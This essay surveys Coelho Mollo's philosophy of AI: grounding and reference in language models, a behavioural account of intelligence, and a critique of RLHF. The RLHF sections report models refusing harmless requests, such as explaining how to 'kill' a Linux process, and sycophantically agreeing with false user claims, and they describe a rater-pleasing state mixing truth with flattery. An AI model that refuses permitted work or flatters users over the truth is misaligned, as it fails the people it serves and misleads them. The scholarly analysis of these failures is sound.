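Harnad himself was unconvinced. In *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, June 2023), he commented on the preprint's abstract, having only skimmed the paper. He agreed that most words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words. In earlier work on dictionaries, he and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 grounded words are enough to define all the rest. But he insisted that a speaker must ground those first words directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they refer to. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they already have enough direct experience to understand what they hear, whereas a language model has none. Harnad thought that an autonomous robot might be able to ground words directly, but that a system confined to text never could.

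The uranium example doesn't answer this, because someone who learns about uranium from a book has already lifted heavy things and touched metal. Coelho Mollo and Millière now acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case. They also seem to miss Harnad's point when they object to sensorimotor grounding in the 2025 revision, because he requires contact with apples themselves, not just with representations of apples. The published version appears to deal with this. Rhee (2026) writes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that the published version counts direct contact between sensors and the world as a form of sensorimotor grounding, but denies that reference requires such contact.

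They still disagree about where the chain of words has to connect to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can do so through other people, while Harnad thinks it must do so within the system itself, or the words mean nothing *to* the system. He seems to want something closer to understanding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed to find.

Cojocariu objects, without relying on the notion of understanding, that the world doesn't control a language model's states in the way it controls a frog's. Certain cells in a frog fire when a fly crosses its field of vision and stop when the fly is gone. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from such cases, in which the animal's own survival depends on representing the world correctly. A language model's states derive instead from people's encounters with the world. Cojocariu asks us to imagine settlers who take a language model to Mars.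 They soon change how they use "outside", because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

The example shows that a model can be badly out of date, but it is less clear that it fails to refer. Its advice is dangerous because it is wrong about conditions outside, and only something with content can be wrong. A laboratory frog that snaps at pellets also relies on a history that no longer fits its surroundings, and teleosemantics treats this as a standard case of misrepresentation. Cojocariu's question about what training selects for is more serious than his point about the missing live connection.

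### Words or internal states?

Grindrod objects to the appeal to fine-tuning for a different reason. Models were already impressive before fine-tuning, and their performance is what made people ask about meaning. He finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content. The 2025 revision replies that impressiveness and meaning are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive output without any. This seems right, because a small change in training can change what counts as success even if it barely changes what the model can do.

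Grindrod proposes using theories of linguistic meaning in place of theories of mental content. Words belong to a language that existed before any particular speaker, and he argues that a model can use them meaningfully by depending on that language, even if it has no contentful states of its own. Like Pepp's consumerist view, this leaves open whether anything inside the model represents the world. By contrast, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a model's sentences have no meaning, because a speaker's intentions are needed to determine what words mean and language models have no such intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to reject that argument too, because they hold that contentful internal states can make a model's outputs meaningful.

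Rhee, a physicist, is more sympathetic. He accepts the shift from symbols to vectors but thinks that describing a representation as "hooking onto" an object makes reference look like a single link between a word and a thing. To refer to Paris, a speaker has to tell it apart from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and draw the right inferences. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile and suggests that training stores such profiles across many of a model's numbers. The addition is useful because it describes what researchers could look for inside a model. But it can't replace the condition about history, because an accidental duplicate of a trained model would distinguish the two cities just as well without that history.

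### Robots, agents and "alien" content

In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how well their account fits newer systems. Developers now train robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics jointly on images, language and records of movement. Training can select some of these models' states because they help the robot act successfully, which makes those states better candidates for reference than those of a language model attached to a separate controller.

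AI agents raise a different problem because they may combine several language models with external memory and software tools, and it isn't obvious which part has the content. It could be the underlying model, a planning component or the whole system while it runs. The authors suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories. They also leave open whether theories designed for animals suit neural networks. Any replacement theory would still have to explain error, identify the states that carry content and help predict what happens when researchers alter them.

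Their last question is what language models represent, if anything. A model's training is so unlike an animal's life that its states may track features of the world for which people have no concepts. The authors call such content "alien". As a fairly mundane example, a model trained to win raters' approval might have a state that tracks a mixture of what is true and what people like to hear. A researcher who labelled that state "true" would be only partly right.

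## What does he say about intelligence, AI research and alignment?

If language models represent features of the world for which people have no concepts, they may also be intelligent in ways that human tests miss. Coelho Mollo worked on a version of this problem before he wrote about language models. In *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), he looks for an account of intelligence that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers could share.

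He finds fault with each field's current notion of intelligence. Psychologists often measure intelligence with tests that require language or mathematics, and they disagree about what the tests measure. AI researchers take human intelligence as their standard but rarely explain what they mean by it. Researchers who study animals call some species more intelligent than others, typically without clear criteria. Coelho Mollo admits that he is tempted to drop the word, but he keeps it because he thinks a better notion could help these fields work together. That notion would have to avoid favouring any species, origin (evolved or designed) or kind of internal mechanism. It should also stay fairly close to how scientists already use the word, and capture something that "cognition" and "rationality" do not.

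These requirements lead him to look only at behaviour. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is often enough:

- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in light of the system's earlier dealings with the world.

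He took these four features from existing definitions, which agree more than researchers tend to notice. He treats them as symptoms of intelligence and doesn't claim to have found its essence. The phrase "often enough" is deliberately vague, but it rules out a lucky success. Requiring generality rules out a program that can only recognise objects in pictures, however well it does so.

Ned Block raised a classic objection to behavioural accounts of intelligence in 1981. He imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table of sensible responses. It would behave just like a person, but Block thought it obviously wasn't intelligent. Coelho Mollo answers that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a working criterion for real systems may fail in contrived cases. This seems right about the table, but a smaller version of the problem does occur. If a language model saw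 a test question during training, its correct answer is poor evidence of generality. We therefore often need to know how a system was built to tell whether its behaviour is general, which makes the criterion harder to apply than he suggests.

He finished the article before ChatGPT appeared, and its criterion is hard to apply to chatbots. They do well on generality and flexibility, but their goals are less clear. A chatbot's goal could be to predict text, to please raters or to do what the user asked. It adapts to what a user says during a conversation, but its internal numbers change only when its developers train it again. An AI agent that pursues a task over many steps and keeps notes on what went wrong is a better candidate.

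### Cognition and rationality

Coelho Mollo distinguishes intelligence from cognition, and he defines cognition by internal processes. Cognitive scientists study habits, perceptual biases and innate abilities as well as reasoning and planning, so he thinks "cognition" should cover all of these. He doesn't settle which processes are cognitive. Many researchers say cognitive processes are computations over representations. Others say they are the processes by which a living thing maintains and organises itself, which would mean even bacteria have cognition. He finds the computational answer more promising because the alternative could turn most of biology into cognitive science.

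Some philosophers and scientists attribute a little intelligence to bacteria, fungi and plants. Coelho Mollo objects that this adds hardly anything to the claim that they are cognitive. He prefers to reserve "intelligent" for systems that meet a higher standard, and thinks experiments should determine whether any plant or bacterium meets it.

Rationality is narrower still, because it involves meeting a standard of good reasoning or optimal choice. A system can meet such a standard in one domain without being intelligent. Coelho Mollo's examples are Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which chose winning moves in chess and Go but could do nothing else. An artificial system might also be intelligent without being cognitive, if cognition requires self-maintenance.

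### Which intelligent behaviour needs representations?

According to a popular hypothesis, intelligent behaviour comes from computing over internal representations. Coelho Mollo thinks this is too broad, because cognitive scientists also use representations to explain behaviour that is rigid, narrow or unlearned. Having representations therefore can't distinguish intelligent systems from other systems.

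He hypothesises, more specifically, that highly general and flexible behaviour requires a system to store information it can reuse in other situations, revise that information as it learns, and combine old representations in new ways to deal with something new. Language shows how powerful such combination can be, since a speaker can build an indefinite number of sentences from a limited stock of words. Fodor's internal language would have the same power, but Coelho Mollo doesn't think a system needs anything so strict. A neural network could come close enough to that power with overlapping representations that combine under loose constraints.

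Many intelligent animals may need less than this. An animal might need only something like a map to find its way around a territory, or a tree diagram to keep track of who is related to whom. Still simpler structures may be enough for less flexible behaviour. Coelho Mollo adds that even the richest representations explain only part of what an intelligent system does, because its body and surroundings contribute too. People, for example, use landmarks, written notes and one another to store information they would otherwise have to remember.

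### Exploring other kinds of intelligence

Coelho Mollo worries that if researchers take living things as the standard, they will overlook forms of artificial intelligence that are very unlike biological ones. His 2025 article on this subject, "AI-as-exploration: Navigating intelligence space" (*Theoria*), discusses what people can learn about possible kinds of intelligence by building AI systems, with the combination of concepts as a case study.

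A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so one can't work out what a typical pet fish is like just by averaging the two concepts. Combining concepts is therefore a good test of the combinable representations that Coelho Mollo associates with highly flexible behaviour. The benchmark task he helped write in 2021 tests this ability. Any results from that period are now of historical interest, since developers have replaced the models. They are also still hard to interpret, because a model could match people's answers without combining concepts as people do.

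Coelho Mollo (2026) addresses this difficulty in a preprint announced on 1 December. Benchmarks measure how well a model performs a task, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the model for the computations that produce its behaviour. He wants to connect the two approaches by cautiously borrowing from work on cognitive ontology, the study of which categories, such as "working memory" and "attention", scientists should use to divide up the mind.

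He said he had been presenting the material for over a year, so a talk he gave in Berlin in October 2025 is probably an earlier version. In the talk's abstract, *Functional Ontologies for AI systems*, he proposes that AI researchers need separate, well-supported categories for tasks, capacities and mechanisms. Othello-GPT, the board-game model, can illustrate the difference. Its task is to predict a legal move. The capacity that helps it do so is tracking the board, and the mechanism includes the internal states that encode the position. A benchmark score measures only performance on the task. Another model might get the same score by memorising common sequences of moves, but would probably do worse in unusual games.

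It is harder to decide where the categories for capacities should come from. Neuroscientists face the same problem, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a dispute between top-down and bottom-up approaches. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that psychological categories must eventually correspond to sensible categories for the brain. Some concluded that researchers should start from the brain and rebuild psychology to match. Critics reply that the match need not be one-to-one, since a single task may require several basic operations.

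Coelho Mollo's caution about borrowing from cognitive science seems sensible, because an AI researcher who starts with human categories may look for "memory" or "reasoning" in a network that isn't organised that way. Starting with the network has its own risk, since the researcher may find mechanisms without knowing what they contribute to anything a user cares about. Unlike neuroscientists, AI researchers can alter any part of a network and run it again, so they could check whether a proposed capacity predicts how the model will fail.

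### Helpful, harmless and honest

Coelho Mollo's main contribution on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values, is an article with six co-authors. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani et al., 2025) criticises the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make language models safe and ethical. A preprint appeared in June 2024 as *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*. All seven authors contributed to the whole text, but Coelho Mollo was mainly responsible for the section on internal tensions, except for the part on sycophancy, which Dahlgren Lindström led.

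They accept that RLHF has improved language models. Their target is the claim that it aligns models with human values by making them helpful, harmless and honest. Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed these three goals in 2021, partly because they are simple and memorable. The critics think the simplicity hides several conflicts:

- An assistant that was as helpful as possible would carry out harmful requests. One that was as harmless as possible might refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program.
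- A refusal can itself do harm. If a model won't tell a story about a transgender person, it implies that there is something wrong with the subject.
- Sycophantic agreement with users can look helpful to raters while making answers less honest. In one experiment, models became much worse at simple sums after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446.

Developers have also left the goals rather vague. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and others, who mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Raters judge isolated examples, but much of the harm depends on who uses a model and where. They may also guess at what their mostly Western employers want. Even when they follow their own values, they can't represent everyone, and values change after training ends.

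Developers can replace the human raters with a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Harrison Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this makes ranking answers ten times cheaper. But the model can make factual errors when it rates answers, and developers still have to tell it what to prefer. One instruction the critics discuss is to pick the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The critics point out that these virtues can conflict, and that a polite answer may still be harmful.

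The best reply is probably that conflicts between goals don't make a training method useless. Doctors have to be both honest and kind, and medical training can still improve them. When a rater prefers a model that explains the Linux command but refuses to help make napalm, she has weighed helpfulness against harm in two cases. Developers can correct excessive refusals with more examples like these, and make the criteria less vague by writing down how to resolve common conflicts. This answers much of the complaint about inconsistency, but not the question of who should resolve the conflicts, because a company that publishes detailed principles has still chosen them for everyone who uses its product.

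The critics' argument about honesty is weaker. They say that language models can't introspect, and so can't honestly report how certain they are. But a model could give well-calibrated answers without rich introspection if it had an internal state that tracked how likely its answer was to be right, and training could reward it for using that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own argument about fine-tuning suggests how a state might acquire such a function. The critics also say that models can't reason, which is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was when they wrote. They don't need this claim to make their good point about explanations, because a model can reason well and still give a reason for its refusal that had nothing to do with why it refused.

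### Friendliness and deception

In the section that Coelho Mollo led, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that RLHF makes models easier to use partly by making them sound human. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" implies that it has feelings, and even the word "I" suggests that someone is there. People readily attribute minds to machines, and knowing how a chatbot works may not fully prevent this. Users may then trust the chatbot too much or treat it as a confidant or romantic partner.

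The authors hold the designers responsible for any deception, not the models, because they think models have no intentions. If designers mean to mislead users, that is deception in the ordinary sense. Even if they don't, they have released systems whose outputs systematically mislead people, after training them in ways that strengthen the tendency. The authors think this is arguably deception too.

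"Deception" seems too strong for a company that misleads people by accident, though "negligence" might fit if the company knows about the effect and does nothing. It's also unclear whether developers face a real trade-off. A chatbot could answer a tax question clearly without apologising or claiming to understand how the user feels. If developers asked raters to mark down such phrases, the model might become slightly less charming but no less useful. The trade-off is more serious for a companion chatbot, whose appeal depends on seeming to care.

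### Safety beyond the model

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want to treat AI safety as a sociotechnical discipline, which means studying a model together with the people, organisations and rules around it. They borrow the idea of the "curse of flexibility" from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Physical materials limit what engineers can build, but software lets them build systems too complicated for anyone to specify safely. A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case. Mirroring a user's views may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, and the chatbot's developers can't list all the situations in advance.

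Coelho Mollo and his co-authors therefore recommend that developers look at what happens after people use a model's answers. In a method called hindsight simulation, for example, raters see the simulated consequences of an exchange before they judge it. They also want affected communities and democratic institutions to help decide what counts as safe. Most controversially, they say the field should stop building or relying on very large general-purpose models and prefer smaller ones with limited purposes.

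They cite *ACROCPoLis* (2023), the fairness framework that Coelho Mollo wrote with Aler Tubella and nine others, to support assessing AI in its context of use. The framework is meant to help people make sense of fairness rather than to give a single definition of it.

A smaller model with one purpose is easier to test, and a hospital might well prefer one for reading scans. But people value general-purpose models for the flexibility that he and his coauthors distrust, and companies will probably go on building them. For those models, institutions can't replace training, because no regulator can supervise every answer. He and his coauthors seem to accept this, since they describe technical interventions as one part of a larger effort. They therefore make a stronger case against relying on RLHF alone than against using it.

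They defend their recommendation about large models on grounds of engineering, local needs and environmental impact, and it is not a call for a temporary pause. They also object to describing frontier models as having inherently "dangerous capabilities", because they think the label "frontier" makes flawed products seem normal. They don't give a timeline for advanced AI or estimate the risk of catastrophe. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology was mainly responsible for these recommendations, so they are poor evidence of Coelho Mollo's own views on either question.

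### Chatbots and self-respect

Coelho Mollo returned to human-like chatbots in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025), written with two Umeå colleagues. The three argue that some ways of using a chatbot offend the user's own dignity. The final version appeared in February 2026.

People who respect each other as moral agents recognise each other as able to make claims and answer for what they do. Current chatbots imitate the language of such relationships, but the authors hold that these systems lack the moral and rational capacities to take part in them. A user who treats a chatbot as a fellow moral agent therefore gives recognition that it can't return. The authors consider this a failure of self-respect, and even a way of debasing oneself, whether or not the chatbot insults or misleads the user.

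One might object that people often act respectfully towards things that can't respect them, without debasing themselves. Parents talk politely to babies, who can't yet return moral recognition. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that babies matter morally in their own right, whereas chatbots don't. Saying "please" or "thank you" to a chatbot out of habit is a harder case, because the user may only be using the easiest form of words, much as someone might swear at a printer without thinking it deserves blame. The argument works better for a user who feels obliged to consider a chatbot's feelings, or who seeks its forgiveness.

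The argument also assumes that moral recognition depends on capacities that chatbots lack. Some philosophers instead hold that people have moral status because of how they interact with and come to value one another. *Dangerous liaisons* describes this relational view and argues that social AI creates a problem for it. If people begin to include chatbots in these relationships, it is harder to explain why chatbots should have no moral status. Van der Rijt and colleagues can avoid this problem by insisting that the capacities are necessary, but then their conclusion applies only as long as chatbots lack them.
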